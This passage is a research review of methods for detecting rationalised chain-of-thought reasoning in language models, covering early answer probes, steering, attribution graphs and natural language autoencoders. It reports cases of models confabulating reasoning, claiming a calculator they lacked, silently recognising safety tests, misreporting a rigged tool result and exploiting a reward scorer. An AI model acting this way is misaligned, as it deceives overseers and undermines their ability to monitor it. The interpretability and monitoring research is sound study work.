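A convincing test of silent rationalisation would use the controls already described, which are traces that give the same answer to the same question, labels from repeated runs, and a strong text classifier that also has the prompt. The probe would also have to predict rationalisation better than the model's probability of admitting the influence does, without flagging traces that discuss an influence that did not determine the answer.

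Researchers should then test the probe on an influence that isn't in the prompt, so that later activations can't retain a copy of it. Howe and Carroll's models would make a good test because they acquired their preferences through training. Researchers could give the original model and the trained one the same prompts, keep the questions on which training changed the answer, and compare the trained model's traces on them with traces in which the original model reached the same answer. Because the two models have different weights, the test should also include questions on which training had no effect. If the probe also flagged the trained model's traces on those questions, it would only be detecting which model produced them.

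## Answers that can be decoded before the reasoning ends

A test with hints can show that something changed a model's answer, but not when the model settled on the new one. The timing matters because reasoning is post hoc only if the model has already reached its conclusion when it writes the reasoning. Two 2026 studies look for when the conclusion forms by decoding the answer from the model's activations before or during the reasoning. Neither study uses hints. Their probes predict the answer itself, whereas Mirtaheri and Belkin's early probes predicted whether a model would follow a hint.

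### Decoding the answer before the first word of reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, gave yes-or-no questions to five small models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. These are instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests but not, as with reasoning models, to deliberate at length. The models reasoned step by step before answering, in the style of worked examples in the prompt. The questions came from four tasks:

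- Anachronisms: does a sentence contain something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima?
- Logical Deduction: does a statement fit the clues about the order of three objects?
- Social Chemistry: is an action, such as "keeping things clean", appropriate?
- Sports Understanding: is a sentence about an athlete plausible?

The researchers took the residual stream at the last token before the reasoning and trained a difference-of-means probe on it. This is a linear probe whose weights come from two averages:

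w = μ_yes − μ_no

Here μ_yes is the average activation vector for the training questions that the model went on to answer yes, and μ_no is the average for those it answered no. For example, if μ_yes = (2, 1) and μ_no = (0, 2), then w = μ_yes − μ_no = (2, −1). The vector x = (1.5, 1) scores 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2. This is higher than the 0.5 scored by the midpoint of the two averages, (1, 1.5), so x lies on the yes side. The probe has no other weights to fit, which limits how closely it can follow chance patterns in the training data.

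The probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. The positive cases were traces that ended in "yes", whether or not the model rationalised, so this AUC isn't comparable with those of the rationalisation detectors in earlier sections.

Cox and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. Its AUC exceeded 0.9 on Anachronisms but was considerably lower on the other three tasks. They suggest that reasoning models do more of the computation that determines the answer while writing.

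### Steering the model towards the other answer

To test whether the model uses the information that the probe detects, Cox and colleagues applied steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model generates text:

x ← x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards yes, and a negative α pushes it towards no. With α = −1, the vector (1.5, 1) from the example becomes (−0.5, 2), and its score falls from 2 to −3. The researchers pushed the model towards the opposite answer on questions it had answered correctly.

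Any large disturbance might change an answer, so the test was repeated with vectors of the same length at right angles to w. In the example, adding one such vector, (1, 2), moves x just as far, to (2.5, 3), but leaves the score at 2. If only the push along w changes the answer, the effect depends on the direction of the disturbance, not just its size.

According to the conference abstract, steering along w changed the answer in over 50% of cases, significantly more often than the control vectors did. A later version of the paper replaces "over 50%" with "often" and reports that the flip rate substantially exceeded the control for most combinations of model and task. The 50% figure therefore does not hold for every model, and it also depends on α. Stronger steering changes more answers but eventually makes the text incoherent. Steering GPT-OSS-20B had a negligible effect compared with the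 control, even on Anachronisms, where the probe worked well.

The experiment doesn't establish that an early decision persisted until the final answer, because the researchers added the vector at every token after the prompt, including those of the answer itself. Part of the effect may come from the vector directly making "yes" or "no" more likely when the model gives its answer. The researchers acknowledge this and propose stopping the steering before the answer phrase. Steering only at the last token before the reasoning would test early commitment even more directly.

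It is also uncertain what the direction w represents. When the researchers looked at which vocabulary words it most promotes, they found "impossible" for Anachronisms and "unacceptable" for Social Chemistry, among many meaningless fragments. They conclude that the probes detect general concepts from which the answer follows, rather than a stored message such as "my answer is B".

An explanation may be accurate rather than a rationalisation even when the answer could be decoded before the explanation was written. For example, a model may represent an iPhone at Iwo Jima as impossible while processing the question, and then write that iPhones did not exist in 1945. That explanation may correctly report why the model answered as it did.

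### What a reader could catch in the steered reasoning

The models had first answered correctly, so every push that changed an answer made it wrong. The reasoning given for these wrong answers often had one of two flaws.

Cox and colleagues use the term non-entailment for true premises that do not support the conclusion. One question describes a fruit stand where limes are the cheapest fruit, then asks whether it is plausible that limes are the cheapest. The steered model repeated that limes were the cheapest and answered no. A reader can catch this without outside knowledge by comparing the model's premise with its answer. The mistake would be harder to detect with a classifier that counts words, because every word is ordinary and the mistake lies in how the sentences relate.

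In confabulation, the model invents a premise that makes the wrong answer follow. One question said that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament and asked whether Ada finished first. When steered towards yes, the model wrote that "Mel finished above Ada, which means Ada finished above Mel". A reader who has the question can catch this too, but needs outside knowledge to catch other inventions. In an earlier version of the experiment, Gemma 2 9B defended the claim that the basketball player De'Aaron Fox had scored a bicycle kick by describing the kick as common in basketball.

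The hardest cases to catch involve judgement. When asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, a steered model equated it with whistleblowing and called it commendable. GPT-5-mini, the researchers' judge, counted that equivalence as a false premise, but some readers would accept it.

GPT-5-mini classified the flaws in a sample of 200 responses, using the question, the correct answer, the model's answer and the full response. It found only faulty logic in 40, only false premises in 47, both in 108 and neither in 5. When it classified the same responses again, it gave the same label in 81.5% of cases, and it relabelled over a quarter of the single-flaw responses as having both. Clear examples of either flaw alone are therefore a minority. A response with false premises that don't support its conclusion is weak evidence that the model was constructing an argument for an answer, because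 the steering may simply have disrupted the model.

Cox and colleagues argue that the confabulations count against that explanation, because inventing the one false premise that an argument needs takes intact reasoning. This is a fair reply to the idea that the model broke down. But the push towards "plausible" may have led the model to treat a bicycle kick in basketball as plausible, and it may then have reasoned straightforwardly from that changed belief.

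The flaws also aren't specific to rationalisation. Valid reasoning from true premises can't reach a false conclusion, so any trace that argues for a wrong answer to a factual question must contain a false premise or a faulty step, even if the model made an ordinary mistake. A model that settles early on the right answer can support it with true premises and a valid argument, leaving no flaw for a reader to find. To learn whether invented premises indicate an early decision, researchers would have to classify the models' unsteered mistakes in the same way and compare the rates.

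### Three ways to look for a settled answer midway

*Reasoning Theater* follows the answer through the reasoning of two much larger models trained to deliberate, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions all have four options. They come from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and from GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions. At each point in a trace, the researchers used three methods to predict the letter that the model would finally give:

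- An attention probe combines the activations of all the tokens so far. The researchers trained it on MMLU traces cut off at random points, then applied it to GPQA-Diamond without further training.
- Forced answering works much as it did for Ivanova and colleagues. The researchers close the reasoning early, insert the opening of an answer and read off the probabilities of the four letters.
- An LLM monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gets the question and the partial reasoning. Its instructions forbid it to solve the question itself. It has to look for phrases that favour or reject an option, and to reply "N/A" if it finds no clear preference.

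Averaged over all positions in R1's MMLU traces, a linear probe on single tokens predicted the final answer only 31.9% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the attention probe, so the attention probe was necessary here. Linear probes succeeded in Cox and colleagues' study, but on an easier task. They had to choose between two answers at one fixed position, rather than among four at any token in a long trace.

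On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were far above chance from the first step, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started lower and rose more gradually. The researchers summarise this by comparing the slopes of the accuracy curves. The table gives the average difference between the slope for the monitor and the slope for each of the other methods:

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
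|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If position runs from 0 at the start of the trace to 1 at the end, a value of 0.417 roughly means that the monitor gained 42 percentage points more than the probe over the trace. The probe had less to gain because it already did well at the start. *Reasoning Theater* interprets high values as performative reasoning and values near zero as genuine reasoning.

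A value near zero is weaker evidence than this suggests, because it shows only that the two curves rise at the same rate. If the probe's accuracy rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and the monitor's from 0.1 to 0.5, the slopes would be equal even though the probe stayed 40 points ahead. Some early information seems to be present on GPQA-Diamond. The main text describes all three methods as starting around chance, but an appendix reports that the probe and forced answering were both wrong on only 40% of R1's questions at the start. Two independent random guesses would both be wrong on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56%. For GPT-OSS, the value on GPQA-Diamond is also about half that on MMLU, so the reasoning on GPQA-Diamond isn't clearly genuine by this measure.

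Training the probe on MMLU is unlikely to be the only cause of the difference between the two sets of questions, because forced answering, which needs no training, shows the same pattern.

Results from smaller models are consistent with the explanation that easy questions need less reasoning. The researchers repeated the MMLU test on four models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Averaged over the trace, the best probe's accuracy rose with model size, from 55.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73.4% at 32 billion. Probes could barely decode the smallest model's answer at the start, and the answer became clear only in the second half. The small model may need to reason through questions that R1 can answer from memory.

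The monitor is instructed not to answer the MMLU questions itself, so the comparison is a good test of whether the written reasoning has revealed a preference yet, but a poor test of what activations add to text. Without that restriction, the monitor could probably answer many of the questions correctly. If R1 usually does too, the monitor would often predict R1's final answer before reading any of its reasoning.

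In their summary of *Reasoning Theater*, the researchers add that "performative" does not imply deception. Training rewarded these models for correct answers, and the reward did not require them to disclose an answer as soon as they had one.

### Backtracking and changes of mind

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". If the answer were already settled by then, a monitor that treated these phrases as signs of real checking would be misled. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark three kinds of turning point: corrections of earlier steps, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They then separated out the traces in which the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% at every step.

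Turning points were about twice as common in traces where the probe did not show steady confidence. The probe showed steady confidence in 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces. Those 215 traces contained 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the probe showed steady confidence in 124 of 514 traces, and the corresponding rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

This supports the view that backtracking often reflects real uncertainty, but *Reasoning Theater* overstates this in its abstract, which says that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. At 0.020 turning points per step, a confident trace of 50 steps would contain one on average, so a monitor couldn't treat a single "wait" as proof that the answer was still open.

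It is less clear whether a model changes its answer before it writes about the change. The researchers defined a shift as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading answer, and looked for turning points in the next ten steps. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one. On GPQA-Diamond, the difference disappeared for R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS. The results also changed substantially with the shift size and number of steps chosen, so they don't establish which comes first.

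Two of R1's traces show that a confident early prediction from the probe may or may not match the final answer. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave the final answer over 90% before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about printing an item from a list-like object in Python 3, the probe's top answer was at first B, which would be right in Python 2, and its confidence in B rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the two versions and changed its answer, so a detector that treated an answer as settled at 90% would have been wrong about this trace.

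### Stopping early

If the answer is already settled, generating the rest of the reasoning wastes computation. *Reasoning Theater* stopped each trace when a probe's confidence in one answer passed a threshold, and took the probe's prediction as the answer. Its abstract reports up to 80% fewer tokens on MMLU and 30% fewer on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

*Reasoning Theater* also gives results for a threshold of 95%:

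| Questions | Tokens saved, R1 | Tokens saved, GPT-OSS | Accuracy kept, R1 | Accuracy kept, GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.7% | 61.3% | 96.7% | 94.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 26.1% | 100.8% | 98.2% |

The last two columns are relative to the accuracy with full reasoning. If R1 answered 90 of 100 MMLU questions correctly after full reasoning, it would answer about 87 correctly with early stopping. The later reasoning therefore corrected a few more answers than it spoiled. The slight gain on GPQA-Diamond is about one question in a test set of 157.

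These savings are useful to developers, but a step that turns out to be unnecessary may still have been a real check rather than a rationalisation.

### Arithmetic worked out before and during the reasoning

A trace can also contain both kinds of step. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, used arithmetic problems whose required steps are known. One type of prompt is "A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?", where finding B takes one operation and finding A takes two. The model writes out the equations before it gives the answer. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each combination of variable, token position and layer on 10,000 problems, and tested the probes on 2,000 others.

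Before Qwen2.5-7B had written anything, the best probe identified B with 99.7% accuracy and A with 54.7%. Both figures reached 100% during the written reasoning. In problems with three linked variables, accuracy before the reasoning was 99.8% for the variable that took one operation, 49.0% for the one that took two and 25.1% for the one that took three. Other Qwen models and models from the Yi, Llama and Mistral families gave broadly similar results on the first type of problem.

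In such a problem, Qwen has already computed B before it writes "B=5", but it usually computes A as it writes "A=6". Labelling the whole trace "post hoc" or "genuine" would therefore mislabel one of these steps. The pattern is also consistent with the difference between MMLU, where many questions need only recall, and GPQA-Diamond, where most need several steps.

A model may also compute a value early and never use it. Some problems contained an equation that was irrelevant to the answer, such as C=4+5, yet the probes still identified the value of C with 99.1% accuracy before the reasoning began.

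Kudo and colleagues tested whether the early value of B affected the answer by using activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from another prompt. They gave Qwen the problem "A=1+B, B=2+4, A=?", whose answer is 7. At the tokens where the probes could identify B, they inserted activations from a version with B=2+3. Qwen's answer changed to 6, and the same kind of replacement worked in all 2,000 test problems. Replacing the activations at later tokens in the prompt, where the probes did poorly, never changed the answer.

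They then kept the activations for B=5 but forced the model to continue from equations in which B was 6, so that the inserted value conflicted with the written reasoning. In all 2,000 problems, the final answer matched the written equations. The early value had therefore affected the answer by influencing what the model wrote. In terms of the diagram in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, the influence went through the chain of thought instead of bypassing it.

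The test favours the written reasoning, since the forced text ended with "A=1+6" and left the model only one sum to do. Kudo and colleagues also ran it on only one model and one type of problem. But the result clearly shows that a value can still change after it becomes decodable.

### When the answer resists the reasoning

Cox and colleagues found a less clear-cut pattern on their yes-or-no questions. For each model and task, they took 50 correct responses and replaced the reasoning in two ways. They either put an ellipsis in its place, or had GPT-5 make small edits, such as adding a negation, so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the lowest and highest share of changed answers among the five models:

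| Task | Reasoning removed | Reasoning reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical Deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social Chemistry | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports Understanding | 10–52% | 16–54% |

The models usually gave the same answer without the reasoning, so they rarely needed it. This agrees with the early probe results. But when the reasoning supported a different answer, the models changed many of their answers, including most of those on Anachronisms. The researchers conclude that the models form an answer before reasoning but hold it "defeasibly", meaning they can still change it.

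The answers that did not change are the better candidates for rationalisation. On Social Chemistry, the models kept their original answer in at least 62% of cases, although the text contradicted it. This isn't conclusive, because GPT-5's edits made the reasoning false, and a model that was reasoning well could also keep its answer by recognising a false premise and rejecting it.

The two measurements would be more informative together. Researchers could sort the questions by the probe's confidence before the reasoning begins and check whether reversed reasoning changes fewer answers where that confidence was highest. If it does, the probe measures something close to commitment; otherwise, it measures only which answer comes first.

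### Early answers that change, and answers that forcing creates

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, measured how often models keep an early answer. They cut the traces of five open-weight reasoning models, from the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families, after each tenth of their length and made the model answer at each cut. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, accuracy rose from 40.4–50.4% without reasoning to 61.1–79.4% with the full trace, so much of the reasoning was useful. Reasoning also turned a right initial answer into a wrong final one on 4–5% of the questions, and on 7–11% of those in GPQA-Diamond.

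The improvement depended on the content of the reasoning about the question. A random token sequence of the same length barely changed accuracy. Reasoning from a different question changed it by −18.4 to +3.0 percentage points, whereas the original reasoning raised it by 18.1 to 33.1 points. Shuffling the original tokens preserved only a small part of the gain.

The losses from unrelated reasoning also show a weakness of forced answering. The model has to choose a letter, and the text just before can affect its choice, even if that text is about another question. Ballon and colleagues found a related problem in Qwen3-8B, which put an answer in the mathematical formatting for boxed results in 27% of its traces. This made the model more likely to choose A when forced, and accuracy fell between the 90% mark and the end of the trace. Someone who saw only the forced answers might think that the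 model had revised its answer.

A forced answer can also differ from the answer the model would have reached by continuing to reason. Ballon and colleagues gave stronger models the beginnings of reasoning traces in which weaker models had made mistakes. The stronger models often repeated the mistake when they had to answer at once, but often recovered when they could continue reasoning. The forced answer therefore measured where the text so far was leading rather than a decision the model had made.

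The same problem may occur in *Reasoning Theater*. For the imitation models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answering became less accurate in the second half of the trace, but the probe did not. *Reasoning Theater* suggests that forcing may have produced a plausible answer from whatever the model was considering at the time. A probe avoids this because it leaves the text unchanged, but it has a similar limitation. It is trained to name the most likely final answer, so it will give one even when the model has not chosen.

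### Would the question alone have been enough?

An answer may be decodable early just because the question makes it predictable. Suppose a model answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and an unrelated system that receives only the question is also right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The two agree in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases. The unrelated system predicts the model's answers well without access to its activations, so its accuracy is not evidence of when the model reached its answer.

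Even a word-count classifier might do well on some of these tasks. "iPhone" is a strong clue that a sentence about the Second World War contains an anachronism, and words such as "clean" or "steal" often indicate whether people consider an action appropriate. Logical Deduction would be much harder, since rearranging the same words can reverse the answer.

Neither study reports a text classifier trained on the question. The control vectors in Cox and colleagues' experiment test the steering, not the probe. *Reasoning Theater* compares its attention probe with a linear probe and with an attention probe trained on random labels, which scored 28.2%. The random-label comparison can't show that the probe doesn't solve the questions by itself, as the researchers argue it does. Even a probe powerful enough to solve every question would score near chance after training on random labels, because those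 labels contain no information about the answers.

Two results hint that early decoding depends partly on how predictable the answer is. In R1's MMLU traces, the best probes beat chance while the model was still processing the question, before any reasoning. In their study of decisions to speak or stay silent, Mendi and Bent compared a probe applied before the reasoning with a text-only control based on word counts, and the probe's lead was no larger than the spread of the scores.

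A more demanding control would train the same kind of attention probe on a different model's activations for the same questions, and use it to predict R1's answers. If this second probe did as well as the probe on R1, both would be detecting the answer to the question. If the probe on R1 did better, especially on questions that R1 gets wrong, it would be detecting something particular to R1. This control would also account for knowledge and reasoning that a word-count classifier lacks.

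Even a probe that passed this test would detect early answers, including many that the model reached for good reasons. It could also miss rationalisations in which the model is uncertain at first. On Ivanova and colleagues' moral stories, the forced answers in sycophantic traces were generally more uncertain than those in other traces, so a detector that looked for early confidence would tend not to flag the sycophantic ones. To tell whether an early answer is fixed, researchers would have to change the reasoning after the probe becomes confident, for example by adding a true fact that counts against the answer, and see whether the model still gives that answer.

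## Tracing and verbalising the computation behind a justification

Reviewers can use probe scores to decide which traces to check first, but a high score doesn't identify what influenced the model or how that influence shaped the written steps. To call a trace a rationalisation, a reviewer needs to know where the conclusion came from. Anthropic has developed two methods for investigating this. Attribution graphs trace the internal features that led to a particular token, and natural language autoencoders turn an activation vector into an English description.

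### How an attribution graph is built

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes the information at each token. An MLP's neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore train a second network to reproduce the MLPs' output using features, only a small fraction of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". The largest such network for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, has 30 million features.

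To build a graph for one prompt, the researchers:

1. run the model and record which features are active at each token
2. add an error node wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output
3. hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the input to each feature is a simple sum
4. work backwards from the output token, calculate what each feature contributed, and remove the features and links that mattered little
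5. group similar features by hand and label the groups.

A feature's contribution to another feature is its activation multiplied by a weight. Suppose a "4" feature has an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 1.0. If a "divide by 5" feature contributes 1.2 and an error node contributes 0.3, the receiving feature gets 2.5 in total, and the error node's 12% share is unexplained.

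In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph linked "Dallas" to "Texas" and "Texas" to "Austin", and also linked "Dallas" directly to "Austin". When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, Haiku answered Sacramento, which shows that the intermediate step affected the answer.

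### Three ways to arrive at a number

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three arithmetic answers. The first required the square root of 0.64. The graph shows Haiku computing the square root of 64, so its written reasoning was faithful at this step.

The second problem required the cosine of 23423, which Haiku can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph shows no sign of a real calculation, so Haiku was probably guessing. Lindsey and colleagues can't rule out a computation that their method misses, such as a bias towards digits that are common in cosines.

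In the third problem, Haiku had to multiply the same cosine by 5, but this time the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 combine with features for dividing by 5 to activate features for "4 / 5 → 0.8", and Haiku gives 0.8 as the cosine. Multiplying by 5 then produces the user's answer.

A reader with a calculator could tell that 0.8 is wrong, since the cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees. But the error doesn't show whether Haiku guessed the number, because a guess would probably be wrong too. The graph shows that Haiku derived 0.8 from the answer the calculation was supposed to produce.

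This case also shows a weakness in tests that change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match. The last step may be a real calculation even though the number it starts from is a rationalisation. If somebody changed the 0.8 to 0.6, Haiku might well multiply by 5 and answer 3, and the reasoning would then seem to determine the answer, as it did in Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

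### What the interventions confirmed

The graph describes a substitute for the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself by inhibiting groups of features. Inhibiting "say 8" or "4 / 5 → 0.8" made responses beginning with 8 less likely, and inhibiting "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8.

Another test varied the answer the user suggested. On the cosine problem, Haiku consistently wrote reasoning that ended at whatever answer the user gave. On the square-root problem, it always reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This test gives the clearest evidence that the suggestion controlled the outcome, and it doesn't require a graph. The inhibition experiments support the more specific claim that Haiku divided the suggested answer by 5.

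Much of the computation remains unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. On a separate 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the substitute model, without error nodes, predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. Removing minor features and links typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold, but it also reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

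The method's most important gap for studying rationalisation is that it takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph doesn't explain why Haiku used the user's answer. Lindsey and colleagues also chose an artificial problem and had a clear guess about what they would find. They leave open whether unfaithful reasoning has a common signature across prompts, which an automatic detector would need.

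### From a vector to a description and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives one activation vector and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and estimates the vector. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to reconstruct vectors more accurately from those descriptions.

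The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean vector)

The reconstruction score is 0 if the reconstructor always produces the mean vector and 1 if it recovers every vector exactly. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a true description. Suppose a verbaliser wrote "Rome" for every vector about Paris and "Paris" for every vector about Rome. The reconstructor could learn the swapped code and recover every vector, although every description would be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) distinguish identifying an activation from describing it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They compare this problem to the one with chains of thought, where people also treat text produced alongside a process as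 a report on it.

A wholesale swap is unlikely because both copies are first trained on summaries of real text, and the verbaliser is penalised for moving far from that starting point. Translating the descriptions into French hardly reduced reconstruction quality, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. But a partly false description can still help the reconstructor, since even the wrong king's name may indicate which dynasty the text is about.

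Such errors are common. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, claims about general topics were accurate about 64% of the time, and claims about specific details only 24% of the time. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the assertions in the autoencoders' descriptions. The descriptions were still informative, because another model that saw only them classified properties of the source text with 79% to 86% accuracy.

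Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but in Lek and colleagues' reruns on three open-weight models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Neither result supports using FVE as a measure of truth.

Checking descriptions against the text can't confirm the claims of most interest for detecting rationalisation. If a model has an unstated motive, even a correct description of that motive will lack support in the text.

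### Unstated beliefs in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to look for signs that the model recognised safety tests without mentioning it. In one test, Opus learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It declined to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons. Its written reasoning in the example didn't mention a test, but one of the method's descriptions read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

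To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model grade the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each response. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test or benchmark. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, no written output expressed awareness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

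These rates are sensitive to small errors because one flagged description is enough to count a transcript as aware. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.6% of descriptions independently, about 26% of transcripts (1 − 0.994⁵⁰) would count as aware even if none were. The grader agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions, which isn't precise enough to rule out a 0.6% error rate. The low rate on ordinary conversations suggests that errors are much rarer there, but descriptions of benchmark problems may be easier to misread. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a search for open statements of awareness did, because the 50 tokens often fell outside the relevant passage.

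Since nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly, the researchers made three comparisons in which awareness should change:

- Evaluations generally produced higher rates than real use. Two of 50 coding transcripts from real use counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- Steering Opus towards a representation of being tested raised the measured rate on all six evaluations tried, and steering away lowered it.
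- Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, although several differences were within the noise.

These results make it likely that the descriptions reflect something about recognising tests, but the three results are not fully independent because they all use the same verbaliser and grader. A description such as "consistent with swebench task format" may also mean only that the text resembles a benchmark, which is weaker than a belief that a test is under way.

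In another case, an attribution graph supported the descriptions. Opus had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance, and the graph showed that it drew more on this earlier answer than on the tool's result. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only when Opus wrote the misreported answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret them as recognition of the discrepancy, not a plan to deceive.

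The researchers also tested whether changing a description could change behaviour. A user asked Opus for an odd number, while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. Opus answered 42 without mentioning the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. Opus gave odd numbers more often when steered along the difference between these vectors than when steered with a random vector. This is good evidence that the described information affected the answer, but the original behaviour was fragile and could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

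Finding an unstated belief is not enough to show that a model's stated reasons are a rationalisation. In the blackmail test, Opus may have suspected a test and still refused for the ethical reasons it gave. To show that those reasons were a rationalisation, researchers would need evidence that the suspicion settled the decision, for example that Opus chose blackmail when they suppressed the suspicion. The even-number case comes closer to showing an influence on the answer, but Opus wrote no reasoning there that could have been a rationalisation.

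### Tests on hinted answers

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions reveal that a hint caused a wrong answer. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square marking the correct option, followed by one with the square on a wrong option. They ran the last question five times with the hint and five times without it, and kept only questions that got the same answer in at least four of the five runs. They counted a case as influenced if Qwen chose the marked option with the hint but answered correctly without it, and as uninfluenced if Qwen gave the same wrong answer both times. There were 438 cases of each kind, matched on difficulty.

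Claude Opus 4.8 then used 48 labelled examples and the description of the activation at the final square to estimate the probability that the hint had influenced Qwen. Performance improved only during the first 100 training steps. Adding activations from more layers or earlier tokens to the verbaliser's input didn't help, and neither did rewarding accurate claims.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have done without the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin's results count against this as a general explanation, since their probes detected a signal in the same model before it began reasoning. But the two studies used different prompts and token positions. Training a probe on Bazzani and Mossing's activations would show whether the activations lacked this information or the descriptions omitted it.

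Results from a closely related method, *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, give a reason to doubt the descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes still classified the same activations better.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found no benefit in a broader test, which asked AI agents to predict whether changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Agents with access to a natural language autoencoder predicted the behaviour of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B no better than agents that only read the transcript. Access made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions worse. This matters because whether a hint caused an answer is the same kind of question.

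### Explanations beside scores

| | Supervised probe | Attribution graph | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels** | Labelled examples of the behaviour | None for the behaviour, but people label the features | None for the behaviour, but training starts from written summaries |
| **Cost** | Very low per token | Expensive training, then manual analysis of each prompt | Expensive training, then hundreds of generated tokens per activation |
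| **Coverage** | One property, at any number of tokens | One output token at a time, without the causes of attention | Open-ended, but usually one layer and one token at a time |
| **Main risk** | A score that tracks the wrong feature | A plausible path that the model doesn't use | A fluent description with invented content |

Both explanatory methods take too much compute for routine monitoring. Describing one activation takes about 500 generated tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million. Training the autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the initial training on summaries.

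Unlike supervised probes, autoencoders don't require anyone to specify the influence in advance. In one exercise, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Without access to the training data, agents with an autoencoder identified this objective in only 12% to 15% of attempts, but agents with other tools did so in under 3%.

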